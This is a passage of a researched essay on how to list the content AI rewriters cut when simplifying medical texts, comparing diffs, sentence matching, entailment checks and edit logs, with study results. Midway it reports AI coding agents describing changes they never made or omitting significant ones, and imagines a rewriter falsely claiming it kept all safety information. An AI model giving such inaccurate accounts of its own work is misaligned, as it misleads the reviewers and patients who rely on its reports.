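Trienes and colleagues applied this definition to 104 abstracts of medical trials that GPT-4 had simplified. They hired three linguistics students with experience of medical texts as annotators. Two of them annotated each abstract independently, taking a median of 22 minutes per document. The three wrote 1,000 question-and-answer pairs in total.

Of these, 74.1% concerned oversimplifications and 25.9% concerned deletions, so a list of deletions alone would have left out about three-quarters of what the annotators considered lost. This is a serious problem for any system that reports only content with no trace in the summary, as Lin and colleagues' does.

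The proportions would probably differ if the text were shortened more. GPT-4 cut these abstracts by only 13%, from an average of 312 tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 271, so it had little need to delete whole facts. The annotators also applied different standards. One classed 90.1% of their items as oversimplifications, and another classed 68.7%.

The losses were concentrated in technical passages. The methods sections accounted for 41.7% of the questions and the conclusions for 3.5%. About a third of the questions concerned how the researchers had done something, such as measuring patients' need for opioids. Another quarter were about what a general term meant, such as which kind of hip surgery the patients were having.

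Reasons and results made up a larger share of deletions than of oversimplifications. Questions about causes accounted for 12.0% of deletions but 1.6% of oversimplifications, and questions about consequences for 13.5% and 3.0%. Deletions were rarer overall, but a reader who knew only about the oversimplifications would have missed many of the explanations of why a trial took place or what followed from it.

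### Two careful people, two lists

The annotators often disagreed about what to list. Their agreement on whether a given sentence of the original had lost anything was 0.50, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their overlap score for the exact passage and type of loss was only 0.17 out of 1, which means that if each annotator marked five passages in an abstract, fewer than one would match exactly on average.

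Some of this disagreement is trivial, because two people can notice the same loss and highlight slightly different words. When the researchers counted passages as matching if they overlapped by more than half, the score doubled, but only to 0.34, or about one match in three. Even when two annotators marked the same passage, they sometimes asked different questions about it.

Trienes and colleagues asked annotators to imagine a patient who could benefit from understanding the trial, and to focus on what might matter to that patient. These instructions made some disagreement inevitable, because two annotators who imagine different patients will write different lists, and both lists can be good. A list can still be wrong, for instance if it reports a loss that never happened, but whether a missing entry is an error depends on who you think the reader is and what they need.

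This affects how to read the scores of machine-made lists. Trienes and colleagues measured *recall*, the share of real losses that a list names, against the pooled items of both annotators. They tested models from 2023.

| System | Items per abstract | Human items fully matched | Human items partly matched | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.6 | 28.1% | 3.4% | 8.5% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 16.5 | 22.9% | 20.0% | 25.5% |
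| Llama 2 70B | 6.7 | 16.2% | 4.4% | 46.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.9 | 14.2% | 4.1% | 37.3% |

The pipeline splits the original into atomic facts and checks each one against the simplified text. It matched 42.9% of the human items at least partly, more than any other system, but it produced 16.5 items per abstract, compared with 9.6 from the two annotators together. Much of the difference arises because the pipeline treats each atomic fact as a separate item. In an abstract about exercise games for people with Parkinson's disease, the pipeline used four questions to cover four balance tests, while a human annotator covered all four in one question.

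GPT-4's 28.1% understates how well it did, because it wrote about as many items per abstract (4.6) as one annotator, but the researchers compared them with the lists of two. If each of its items could match only one human item, even a perfect list of that length would have reached about 48%. Its result is still low, and the paper concludes that models differ from people in what they treat as a loss.

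GPT-4 also classed 51.6% of its own items as deletions, twice the human share. A reader who saw a deletion label would think the subject was gone, even though the rewrite still mentioned it vaguely.

### When the list outgrows the text

Trienes and colleagues asked annotators for only the losses that mattered to an imagined patient, because annotating every loss would be "intractable" and would "likely overwhelm readers". Even these selective lists are long. An average question and answer take about 42 tokens, so the 9.6 items for one abstract take about 400, compared with 312 for the original abstract. One annotator's items would take about 200 tokens, but someone who read those and the simplified abstract would still read one and a half times as much as someone who read the original.

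Suppose the manufacturer of the blood-pressure tablet also publishes a full leaflet with 120 facts of about ten words each, and a rewriter keeps 40 of them. The rewrite then has 400 words instead of 1,200, and a complete list has to account for the other 80 facts:

| Form of the list | Words on the page | Potassium warning | Storage temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 facts in full | 800 | Listed | Listed |
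| All 80 as three-word labels | 240 | Listed | Listed |
| Ten labels, worst harm first | 30 | Probably listed | Probably missing |
| Eight topic headings with counts | About 30 | Under a heading | Under a heading |

If the list gives all 80 facts in full, the patient still has 1,200 words to read, in a worse order. Labels save space, but few patients will look through 80 of them. A list of ten is short enough to read, but choosing the ten takes another judgment about importance, and the patient can't see the other 70 facts. A second list covering those 70 would need shortening too.

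This regress is a real objection to lists of cuts, and *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some measurements of it. Their system shows clinicians the source sentences that it classifies as important and missing from an AI summary. The researchers aimed to leave no more than 15% of a document's true omissions off the list, on average. They counted an omission as true if a stronger model labelled it as one, using a human-written summary as a guide.

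| Source text | Average length in sentences | True omissions, share of sentences | Sentences the list had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 9.3% | 26.4% |
| Clinic conversations | 52 | 11.4% | 29.3% |
| Hospital records, public dataset | 115 | 48.6% | 62.0% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 43.5% | 72.2% |
| Hospital records, private dataset | 359 | 61.0% | 65.7% |

For the longest records, the list ran to about 236 sentences. A better detector would not shorten it much, because 61% of the sentences in those records counted as both important and missing. The summaries, at a tenth the length of their sources, were too short to hold everything the stronger model marked as belonging in them. Removing repetition would shorten the list a little, since about 19% of its sentences repeated something already on it. If the system can't find any setting that meets the target, it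 shows the clinician the whole source.

Professionals may still be able to use long lists. In a preliminary study, three clinicians completed 75 reviews of summaries of clinic conversations and hospital records. When a system helped by marking possible omissions, the share of true omissions marked by either the clinician or the system rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. But this measure counts omissions the system marked even if the clinician ignored them. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. The clinicians were also trained readers whose task was to check the summaries, and most patients don't read leaflets that way.

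The regress objection does show that every short list involves judgment. A list can still help, because a fact disappears from the patient's view only if both the rewriter and the list-maker leave it out. If the rewriter wrongly drops a fact one time in five, and the list-maker independently overlooks it one time in five, both happen only one time in 25. A fact also doesn't have to be as important to justify a three-word label as it does to justify a ten-word sentence.

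The benefit depends on the two judgments being different. If the same model shortens the leaflet and then picks the ten most important cuts, it may leave the potassium warning out of both the shortened leaflet and the list for the same reason. This is a realistic worry because models' cuts are almost perfectly consistent from one run to the next.

### Grouping cuts by topic

Eight headings such as "Other medicines and supplements (14)" would cover all 80 missing facts in about 30 words, so nobody would have to decide which cuts to mention. The human annotators did something similar when they merged four balance tests into one question.

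But headings oversimplify too. The man with leg cramps may not think of his potassium as a medicine or a supplement, especially if he buys it at the supermarket. The patient who needs a kidney test may not open a section headed "Monitoring". Whoever chooses the headings therefore influences which patients find what they need, even though the text still contains every fact.

Headings also work badly when the rewrite already covers every topic in outline. Trienes and colleagues sorted 120 of the human items by the main questions a lay reader might ask about a trial, and rarely found that the simplified text had dropped all information on one of them. More than half of the items concerned the trial's methods. A grouped list for such an abstract would have one large group, "Methods", on a topic the reader had already read a paragraph about. Grouping should work better for the leaflet, since its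 rewrite doesn't mention tests or storage at all.

### Ranking by a published rule

Someone who has to choose ten cuts to list could at least follow a published rule, such as ranking them by potential harm. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) includes instructions for a model to look for omissions in medical answers and grade the potential harm of each as none, very low, low, medium or high. Sorting the 80 cuts by these grades would probably put potassium near the top and the storage temperature near the bottom. The order depends on the accuracy of the grades, though, and different models may grade the same omission differently.

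A published rule still depends on judgment, but it lets people dispute that judgment. A pharmacist who sees "most harmful first" can object that the kidney test ranks too low, and the van driver can at least tell that the list-maker did not have his concerns in mind. Neither can learn much from a list headed "Key omissions", because the heading doesn't state the rule.

It is less clear that any rule can produce an order most people accept. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, five astrophysicists rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was for a summary to include a study's broader context. Two gave it 1, two gave it 3 and one gave it 4. One rationale was that experts would fill in the context themselves, which would be a poor reason to omit it from a list for lay readers.

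A model may rank the cuts more as an expert would if it is asked to do so as a separate task from cutting. In the same experiments, when the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate importance directly, its ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the experts'. The order in which it dropped information from summaries had a correlation of only 0.25.

Nandiraju and colleagues got a more discouraging result. They asked GPT-4 to choose the three most important entities missing from each text and put them back. The repaired texts were about as similar to the originals as texts with three random entities restored (0.876 versus 0.863, where 1 means identical). Restoring every missing entity gave 0.916. On a measure of shared words, the random choice did slightly better. The researchers conclude that current tools can find missing entities but add little by ranking them.

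That conclusion may be too strong, because similarity to the original is a poor measure of importance. Restoring the potassium warning to a long leaflet would hardly change its similarity score, and might change it less than restoring a paragraph about the tablet's colour.

Lin and colleagues take their ranking from what clinicians have done in the past. They trained a model on 3,500 hospital stays to predict which sentences of the notes a clinician's own summary would cover. The system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and lists those that the AI summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians then reviewed the top ten entries for each of 25 summaries:

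| Source of the ranking | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' past summaries | 56.4% | 28.4% |
| A language model's ratings of importance | 33.2% | 6.8% |

Past practice clearly gave the better list. But the two clinicians agreed on only about half of the entries that at least one of them confirmed, so even with a good ranking they often disagreed about individual cuts. The study didn't measure recall, because clinicians would have had to read the complete records.

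A ranking learned from past summaries will repeat their omissions. If doctors have rarely mentioned storage, the model will rank it as unimportant. A learned ranking is also harder to dispute than a rule about harm. The system's code is public, but a pharmacist can't object to millions of learned numbers as she could to a written rule.

### Letting the reader set the filter

People who disagree about importance could choose their own cut-offs. Both hospital systems allow this in principle. Lin and colleagues' system can consider more or fewer than 100 sentences. Bedi and colleagues' target of 15% is adjustable, and they suggest a stricter target where an omission could cause harm, as in a medication plan for a patient leaving hospital, and a looser one where someone will still check the source.

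Such a dial controls how many cuts the reader sees but leaves their order to the system. The van driver could turn it up and read 40 labels before he reached the storage temperature. The share of omissions left off the list at a given setting can also depend on who is judging. For clinic conversations, the 15% target left off 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's judgment and 21.0% by another's, though this comes from only 15 documents.

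Filtering the cuts by circumstances would serve patients better. On a web page, patients could enter whether they take anything else, work shifts or keep their tablets somewhere hot, and then see the relevant cuts. The man with cramps would see the potassium warning at once. Lin and colleagues propose a similar system for doctors, with a ranking based on their specialty and the clinical question.

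This comes closest to letting readers decide what is important, but someone still has to write the questions. A patient can't filter for heat if the page doesn't ask about it and he doesn't know that heat matters. Readers who skip the questions will see the default list, so the designer still has to decide for them what is important.

### Listing everything and folding it

A web page can keep all 80 cuts and show only the headings until the reader opens one. The folded list takes up as little space as the grouped one, and the reader can still recover every cut. Because the list leaves no facts out, it doesn't need another list to record its own omissions.

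The compiler still has to choose a unit to count. The two methods that found 20.2 and 32.9 facts in the same kind of biography differ by a factor of about 1.6, so the leaflet's 80 cuts could just as well be 130. The number in a heading such as "80 facts left out" depends on how finely the compiler divided the text, even though it looks neutral. If the unit is the sentence, the list may also omit the blurred facts, which were the majority in Trienes and colleagues' data.

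A complete folded list is also almost a second copy of the leaflet. It may be simpler to show the original with the missing passages highlighted, which preserves their order and exact wording. In that case, the list is most useful as an index of short labels that point to the right lines.

Folding seems the best of these four designs, especially if the most harmful cuts stay visible above the headings. The man with cramps would then see "potassium supplements" on the first screen. The van driver would see only "Storing your tablets (3)", but that may make him wonder about the box in his van.

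## How a list of cuts is produced

A careful reader can find the six losses in the blood-pressure leaflet within minutes by comparing it with the rewrite. Technical texts take much longer, and nobody will do this by hand for every page that a language model shortens. Software can compare the two texts, prompt the rewriter to list what it removed, prompt another model to list what is missing, check the original's facts one at a time, or record the cuts as the rewriter makes them.

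To try these procedures, suppose the original leaflet consists of these nine sentences:

| No. | Sentence in the original leaflet | Counterpart in the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | This medicine reduces raised blood pressure. | This tablet lowers your blood pressure. |
| 2 | The usual dose is one tablet once daily, in the morning, with water. | Take one every morning with water. |
| 3 | Avoid potassium supplements during treatment. | None |
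| 4 | Dizziness affects about 1 in 10 people in the first week. | It may make you dizzy. |
| 5 | If facial swelling occurs, stop treatment and seek medical help. | Get help if your face swells. |
| 6 | This medicine is unsuitable during pregnancy. | Do not take it if you are pregnant. |
| 7 | Never take a double dose to make up for a missed one. | None |
| 8 | Store below 25 °C. | None |
| 9 | Patients need a kidney test after two weeks. | None |

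### Comparing words

Programmers compare two versions of a file with a *diff*. It finds the longest series of lines or words that occurs in both versions in the same order, and marks everything else as deleted or inserted. If each sentence is on its own line, a line diff marks the entire leaflet as deleted and the entire rewrite as new, because no sentence is identical in both.

A word diff does little better. The longest series of words that both texts share in the same order has only nine: "this", "blood", "pressure", "one", "morning", "with", "water", "help" and "take". The diff so marks 66 of the original's 75 words as deleted and 22 of the rewrite's 31 as inserted. One of the nine matches is accidental, because it pairs the "take" in the warning about double doses with the "take" in the advice about pregnancy.

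Diffs work well when an editor leaves most words alone, as when a lawyer strikes one clause from a contract, but in a paraphrase the real losses are hard to find among the harmless changes. In *ARB* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-written text, language models' rewrites of human texts had an average edit distance of 0.60 from the originals, where 0 means the same words in the same order. The rewrites were only about a fifth shorter, so most of the difference must have come from rewording.

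### Matching sentences by meaning

An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software can use these numbers to find each original sentence's closest counterpart in the rewritten text, then list the original sentences whose best match falls below a cut-off. If this goes well, it produces the right-hand column of the table, where the four sentences without a counterpart are the four deletions. The sentences about dizziness and swelling do have counterparts, so the list of cuts misses the two facts that were blurred.

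Matching sentences by similarity may produce errors. "Never take a double dose" and "Take one every morning with water" are both about doses, so a low cut-off could pair them, and the list would then omit the advice about missed doses. A high cut-off could fail to pair the two sentences about pregnancy, and the list would then report a loss that never happened.

Embeddings can also be insensitive to missing details. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a football article and a summary that left out some details but was otherwise faithful. An ordinary embedding model gave the pair a similarity of 0.91, while a model trained to be sensitive to facts gave it 0.45. The second score is more useful for finding losses, but it doesn't identify the missing details. The fact-sensitive model also gave 0.89 to a summary that named the right people but badly garbled the facts.

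### Scoring a list

On the leaflet, six facts are lost or blurred and six are kept. A list can be wrong by leaving out some of the first six or by including some of the second six, and these errors need separate measures:

| Measure | Formula | Word diff | Sentence matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Real losses listed ÷ all real losses | 6/6 = 100% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Precision | Real losses listed ÷ all items listed | 6/11 = 55% | 4/4 = 100% |
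| False-alarm rate | Kept facts listed as lost ÷ all kept facts | 5/6 = 83% | 0/6 = 0% |

In scoring the word diff, a fact counts as listed if the diff marks any of its words. By that rule, the diff lists every fact except "with water". Its perfect recall is therefore useless to a patient, who would have to reread nearly the whole leaflet to find what mattered.

Researchers use "false alarm" to mean different things. The percentages for Trienes and colleagues' systems in the previous section are the share of listed items that the simplified text still covered, which is roughly the opposite of precision. Studies of medical notes often report the share of complete notes that a system wrongly flags. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other, especially if it produces long lists.

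### Asking the rewriter

The easiest way to get a list of cuts is to ask the rewriter for one, either in the same reply as the rewrite or afterwards. Suppose it answers, "I removed the storage and missed-dose advice and kept all safety information." Both cuts it lists are real, so the list's precision is 2/2, but it includes only two of the six cuts, so its recall is 2/6. Neither measure counts the false claim about safety information. That claim may do the most harm, because it gives the man with leg cramps a reason not to look further.

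A model that lists its cuts before rewriting can only describe what it intends to cut. If it writes the list afterwards, it has both texts available but may not compare them. One reason to doubt either list is that what models cut agrees poorly with what they rate as unimportant when asked.

*Context or Knowledge* (2026) tested a related kind of self-report in four open models. In its example, a model read a document that gave Tokyo as the capital of France, and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then removed the document or replaced it with an irrelevant fact, and asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. No report changed, although the models could quote the replacement. The reports were still correct, because the answer had come from the first document, but the models evidently didn't produce them by checking the answer against the text now in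 their context. A rewriter that reports its cuts in this way could miss any loss that it didn't register as a cut at the time.

AI coding agents are a closer comparison, because they routinely describe their changes to the people who review them. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with changes in 23,247 contributions by five agents and flagged 1.7% as clear mismatches. The rate ranged from 0.4% to 8.7% across agents. These figures are rough, because in a hand-checked sample the method caught 55% of the mismatches and about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

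The researchers also classified 432 partly or wholly misleading descriptions by hand. Of these, 45.4% listed changes the agent had never made, and 22.0% left out significant changes. Restructuring code without meaning to change what it does is probably programming's nearest equivalent to paraphrase. In descriptions of that work, the most common fault was instead leaving out significant changes, at 40.5%.

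Most descriptions seem sound, however, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also finds that they generally match the edits. A reviewer can also quickly check a description against a diff, because most lines of a program stay the same between versions. A patient who doubts the rewriter's report about the leaflet has no equally quick way to check it.

### Asking a second model

A second model, which didn't make the cuts, has to find them by comparing the two texts. In one of Trienes and colleagues' methods, a model received nearly the same instructions as the human annotators, along with one worked example. It had to locate each loss, briefly explain why it counted as a loss, and then write a question and answer about it.

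Suppose a second model, given the leaflet, lists potassium, missed doses, the kidney test and the frequency of dizziness as cuts. It also lists the limit of one tablet a day, which is a false alarm because "one every morning" in the rewrite conveys that limit. Its recall is 4/6, its precision 4/5 and its false-alarm rate 1/6.

Models probably do better on nine sentences than on long documents. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested models that compare AI-written medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The models were good at spotting added or altered content but little better than chance at spotting omissions. (The research comes from a company that evaluates AI systems, and it favours a method that the company's researchers designed.)

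They explain this by the same problem that makes clickable phrases fail, which is that an omission leaves no words to point at. A model asked "Is anything missing?" therefore has no specific text to check. Fox and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did much better when researchers put a marker wherever they had removed text. A checker can't add such markers without already knowing where the gaps are.

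More detailed instructions help only if they give the model specific things to check for. When Fox and colleagues had a model score notes on several general qualities, it was still poor at noticing omissions. A list of facts from the transcript helped much more, because the model could then look for each one in the note.

Another option is to have a model list changes instead of gaps. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a model receives an AI draft of a hospital summary and a clinician's corrected version, and is told to identify "all observable atomic edits" and characterise each. This suits light editing because there are few edits to find. In a full paraphrase such as the leaflet's, nearly every phrase is an edit, so the model would have to sort through the same clutter as a reader of the word diff.

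### Checking one fact at a time

Trienes and colleagues' fact-by-fact pipeline replaces the open question with many closed ones. A language model splits the original into atomic facts. Another model then runs an *entailment check* on each fact, testing whether the fact must be true if the rewrite is true. It labels the fact "entailed" if so, "contradictory" if the rewrite rules it out, and "neutral" if the rewrite leaves it open. Finally, a language model turns the neutral facts into questions and answers.

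On the leaflet, the check should give these labels:

| Facts from the original | Nearest words in the rewrite | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and dosing (1 to 5) | "lowers your blood pressure", "one every morning with water" | Entailed |
| Not in pregnancy (9) | "Do not take it if you are pregnant" | Entailed |
| Dizziness in the first week in about 1 in 10 people (7) | "It may make you dizzy" | Neutral |
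| If the face swells, stop and get help (8) | "Get help if your face swells" | Neutral |
| Potassium, missed doses, storage, kidney test (6, 10, 11, 12) | None | Neutral |

In principle, this method finds all six losses with no false alarms. It catches the blurred facts because a vague sentence about dizziness doesn't imply a precise one.

To find cuts, a tool has to take the rewrite as true and test the original against it. A tool that looks for invented content does the reverse. The leaflet's rewrite would pass that second test despite its cuts, because all five of its sentences follow from the original.

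The list should also include contradicted facts, which Trienes and colleagues' pipeline doesn't pass on to its final step. If a rewriter changed the dose to two tablets, the rewrite would contradict the original dose, and a list of only neutral facts would omit the most dangerous change in the leaflet.

### Where fact-checking goes wrong

Splitting can damage a fact before anything checks it. If the splitter turns sentence 5 into "Stop treatment" and "Seek medical help", it drops the condition about facial swelling. The rewrite doesn't entail "Stop treatment", so the list would include it as a cut, and patients would read that the original leaflet contained an instruction to stop their tablets.

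*TriQua* (2026), a method for checking the factual accuracy of text, guards against this error. Its instructions tell a model to reject any extracted fact that drops a condition such as "if" or "unless", or a hedge such as "might". But they allow a fact to omit a date, place or instrument if the core action is unchanged. Under that rule, "Patients need a kidney test" could represent all of sentence 9. If a rewriter later kept the test but dropped "after two weeks", the fact would pass the entailment check and the missing timing would not be listed.

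Longer pipelines try to repair such errors. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes one that splits each sentence, identifies facts that need more context, filters them for relevance to a question, and removes repetition. The relevance filter is useful when someone has asked a specific question. For a leaflet, it would be another judgment of importance made before the list exists, and it could easily drop the information about storage.

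The entailment check can also be too strict or too lenient. A strict checker might treat "one every morning" as allowing a second tablet at night, and list "once a day" as lost. A lenient one might count "Get help if your face swells" as covering the instruction to stop. Each mistake affects one fact on the leaflet, but the same kind of mistake would recur throughout a longer text.

Fox and colleagues' pipeline has several safeguards. The model that extracts the facts never sees the note, so the note's wording can't influence which facts it looks for. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest by a written rubric. Without the rubric, two models grading importance agreed only slightly better than chance. The checker then labels each fact as fully present, partly present or absent, and the system rechecks the facts labeled absent. On the leaflet,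 dizziness and swelling would be labeled "partly present".

A single prompt can also tell a model to list the facts and then check each one. Fox and colleagues found that one such prompt worked only when the model could reason at length. The prompt costs much less than a separate pipeline, but in their comparison the pipeline had the advantage of warnings that include the missing fact and its severity.

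Repetition causes trouble for both approaches. In Fox and colleagues' material, 32% of the facts in a note appeared in more than one place. If a rewriter cuts the main statement of a fact but leaves another mention elsewhere in the note, a checker will often find that mention and mark the fact as present. This may be correct for a list of cuts, since the information is still in the note. But a potassium warning that appears only in a sentence about diet is easier to miss than one under "Do not take".

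Entailment can also pass through intermediate statements. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) links atomic statements in a graph and looks for a path of entailments from the model's answer to each relevant source statement. It counts source statements without such a path as missing.

Karkehabadi and colleagues alter the original instead of searching the summary. Their system replaces one fact in the source and measures whether a language model then assigns the same summary a lower probability. Changing "potassium" to "calcium" in the leaflet should leave the probability of the five-sentence rewrite about the same, because nothing in the rewrite depends on that fact. The rewrite should become much less probable if "dizziness" is changed to "headache". The method might also reveal that a figure was blurred, since changing "1 in 10"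 to "1 in 100" should then make little difference. Someone still has to choose the facts and a sensible replacement for each.

### Google's fidelity score

The penalty points that Guidroz and colleagues used to steer Google's simplifier come from a similar check. The checking model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, matches each claim in the original to an excerpt in the rewrite, and also lists claims in the rewrite that match nothing in the original. It can penalise eight kinds of error:

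| Category | Errors and penalty points |
|---|---|
| Information loss | Whole claim missing (2), nuance or connotation lost (2), specificity lost (1) |
| Information gain | False addition (4), off-topic addition (1) |
| Distortion | Loss of factual accuracy (4), significant loss of fidelity (3), minor loss of fidelity (1) |

Losses count against completeness, gains count against entailment (whether the rewrite follows from the original), and distortions count against both. The categories are hard to separate. The missing "1 in 10" looks like lost specificity, for which the rewrite would lose one point, but a checker that classed it as lost nuance would deduct two, the same as for omitting the potassium warning.

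One model simplified 123 short texts, the evaluators scored the results, and another model used the scores to revise the simplifier's instructions. This process ran for 824 rounds, until the improvements levelled off. The developers then chose the final instructions by hand from the best-performing versions and added four examples.

The resulting system still blurs some claims. In one text, it changed a lung disease from "increasingly recognized" to "becoming more common", which is arguably a distortion, because doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it. It also changed "a lack of specific treatment options" to "limited treatment options", which is less precise. Both changes need entries on a list of cuts, even though this text also produced the study's largest gain in comprehension, with 38 percentage points more correct answers to one question.

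The checking model has to identify the lost claims to calculate the score, so compiling a list of them would take little more work. But Google used the results to tune the simplifier. Ardila and Kakarmath describe the Simplify feature as letting the user select a passage, tap an icon and see a simpler version, but they don't mention a list of losses.

### Recording cuts as they happen

All these methods reconstruct the cuts after the rewriter has made them. A system could instead let the rewriter change the text only through commands, record those commands, and produce the list of cuts from the record.

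*Editing as Language* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes commands of this kind designed for AI agents, which accumulate long records of their own work and have to shorten them. The system divides the record into numbered blocks, and the agent can drop a block, rewrite it or append a new one. A "drop" command has to name the blocks it removes. The agent's record doesn't include the commands themselves, but a tool for readers could easily save them.

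Suppose the rewriter of the leaflet may only drop sentences. It issues one command, "drop 3, 7, 8, 9", and software copies those four sentences into the list of cuts. No model has to find the cuts, so the list can't miss any or include false ones. The links to the original wording are also exact. The remaining five sentences keep eight of the twelve facts, including the frequency of dizziness and the instruction to stop if the face swells.

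But this produces an excerpt, and a patient who struggled with the leaflet's language would find it no easier to read. It has 46 words, compared with 31 in the rewrite, and it still uses "facial swelling" instead of "swollen face". Deleting individual words, as Gu and colleagues' fading system does, can shorten sentences further and still leave an exact record of what was cut, but the hard words remain.

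Once the rewriter may paraphrase, the log is no longer guaranteed to show everything that was removed. The command "rewrite 4: It may make you dizzy" records that sentence 4 has changed, but not that the new version lacks "1 in 10" and "the first week". If a rewriter replaced the whole leaflet with a single command, the log wouldn't list any of the individual cuts.

Evidence from document editing suggests that a log of deletions would miss many harmful changes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that deletion explained 70–73% of the damage done by two weaker models, but only 22–27% of the damage done by Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The stronger models mostly altered content incorrectly. These were errors in delegated editing tasks, not deliberate simplifications, but "drop" commands wouldn't have recorded them either.

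Deng and colleagues' agents also learn to judge importance from records of finished tasks, whereas a leaflet writer has no comparable record of what each patient will need. To train the agents, a model reads the complete record of a task and marks a block as safe to edit only if it can identify the event after which the block was no longer useful. Software then checks whether details such as file paths reappear in later actions.

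A log can still make fact-by-fact checking easier if the rewriter has to work one sentence at a time. The "drop" commands would identify the four deletions, so the entailment check would only have to compare the remaining five pairs of sentences. One pair would be "Dizziness affects about 1 in 10 people in the first week" and "It may make you dizzy", and the checker would not have to search any other text.

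## How complete machine-made lists of cuts are

A log of "drop" commands includes every sentence the rewriter dropped. Every other method can miss cuts, and how many it misses depends on what the rewriter did to the rest of the text. If the rest is unchanged, the cuts should be easy to find, though language models have done surprisingly badly at it. If the rewriter reworded all of it, models have missed most of the cuts in the experiments so far.

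### Missing lines in an exact copy

In a basic test of this ability, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models an original document and a copy missing about 10% of its lines, and asked them to list exactly the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences, and code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. For the poems, the prompt described a student reciting from memory who might have skipped lines.

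The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall in one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that copied out the whole original would have perfect recall. The word diff of the blood-pressure leaflet did nearly that, and its recall is perfect, but its F1, which also takes precision into account, is 71%. Matching the leaflet's sentences by meaning gives an F1 of 80%.

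| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

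Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, and both leading models found nearly all the missing numbers. No model scored above 40.0 on the code changes. Mixtral's result is odd because it gets a perfect score at the same length on the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find one out-of-place statement in a long document.

These models all date from June 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. But a high score would have little practical value because, as Fu and colleagues point out, a simple program can solve the task. If a rewriter only deletes sentences, an ordinary diff will list every deletion. The low scores matter more, because a model that overlooks a missing line in an otherwise identical text will probably also overlook a missing fact in a paraphrase.

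In a further experiment with three models, Fu and colleagues varied the share of missing lines from none to half. The models tended to score higher when more lines were missing, especially for poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because heavier cutting leaves more gaps of several lines in a row. A model that has found the start of such a gap can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that is still in the shortened version, but it has to search for each scattered cut separately. *No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) also reports that single scattered deletions are hard to find and long gaps are easy in a similar task.

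In the leaflet example, this pattern is bad for the man with leg cramps. The advice on missed doses, storage and the kidney test fills the last three sentences, so cutting it would leave one long gap. The potassium warning is a single sentence between two that stay. A model would probably find that cut in a text of nine sentences, but in a leaflet of several hundred it is the kind a model would be most likely to miss.

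Reasoning before answering raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 7.9% on average, and took about 8,000 extra tokens per answer, more than the original and the copy together. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were writing out the document again to find the gaps. Moving the instructions from before the two texts to after them lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems from 78.8 to 66.1.

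### Why a gap is hard to find

The same models are very good at finding added text. Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into the documents, about as often as they had removed lines before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick then scored close to 99.5 on the poems, compared with 73.5, 30.2 and 32.8 when they had to find removed lines.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. A reader could spot a line about Hogwarts in a Victorian poem without looking at the original, but can find a missing line only by comparing the two versions. A fairer experiment would insert lines from the same poet.

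Fu and colleagues trace the difference to attention, the mechanism by which these models compare the current position in a text with every earlier one and draw most heavily on those that match best. An inserted line occupies positions in the text, so the model can attend to it directly. A deleted line has positions only in the original, so the model can detect the deletion only by finding that the line has no match in the copy.

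To test this idea, the researchers put a marker in the copy wherever a line was missing. They tried two markers, the words "missing line" in angle brackets and a row of ten underscores. Scores rose by a relative 35.7% on average across the two markers and three models. With the "missing line" marker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 66.9 to 83.3, Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2 to 62.1, and GPT-4.1 mini from 35.5 to 52.1.

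The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. A marker also shows where the gaps are and roughly how many lines to look for, which would help anyone doing the task. Even with every gap marked, the models still missed a lot, and GPT-4.1 mini got only about half of a perfect score. So attention to gaps may be part of the problem, as Fu and colleagues cautiously suggest, but these models evidently also have trouble copying out the right lines.

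### Longer texts and reordered texts

Singhal and colleagues studied how such tasks get harder as texts grow. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on each of 22 tasks. In one, the model is given a passage and a copy with a few whole sentences removed, and must identify those sentences. In another, the pieces of the two texts are in different orders.

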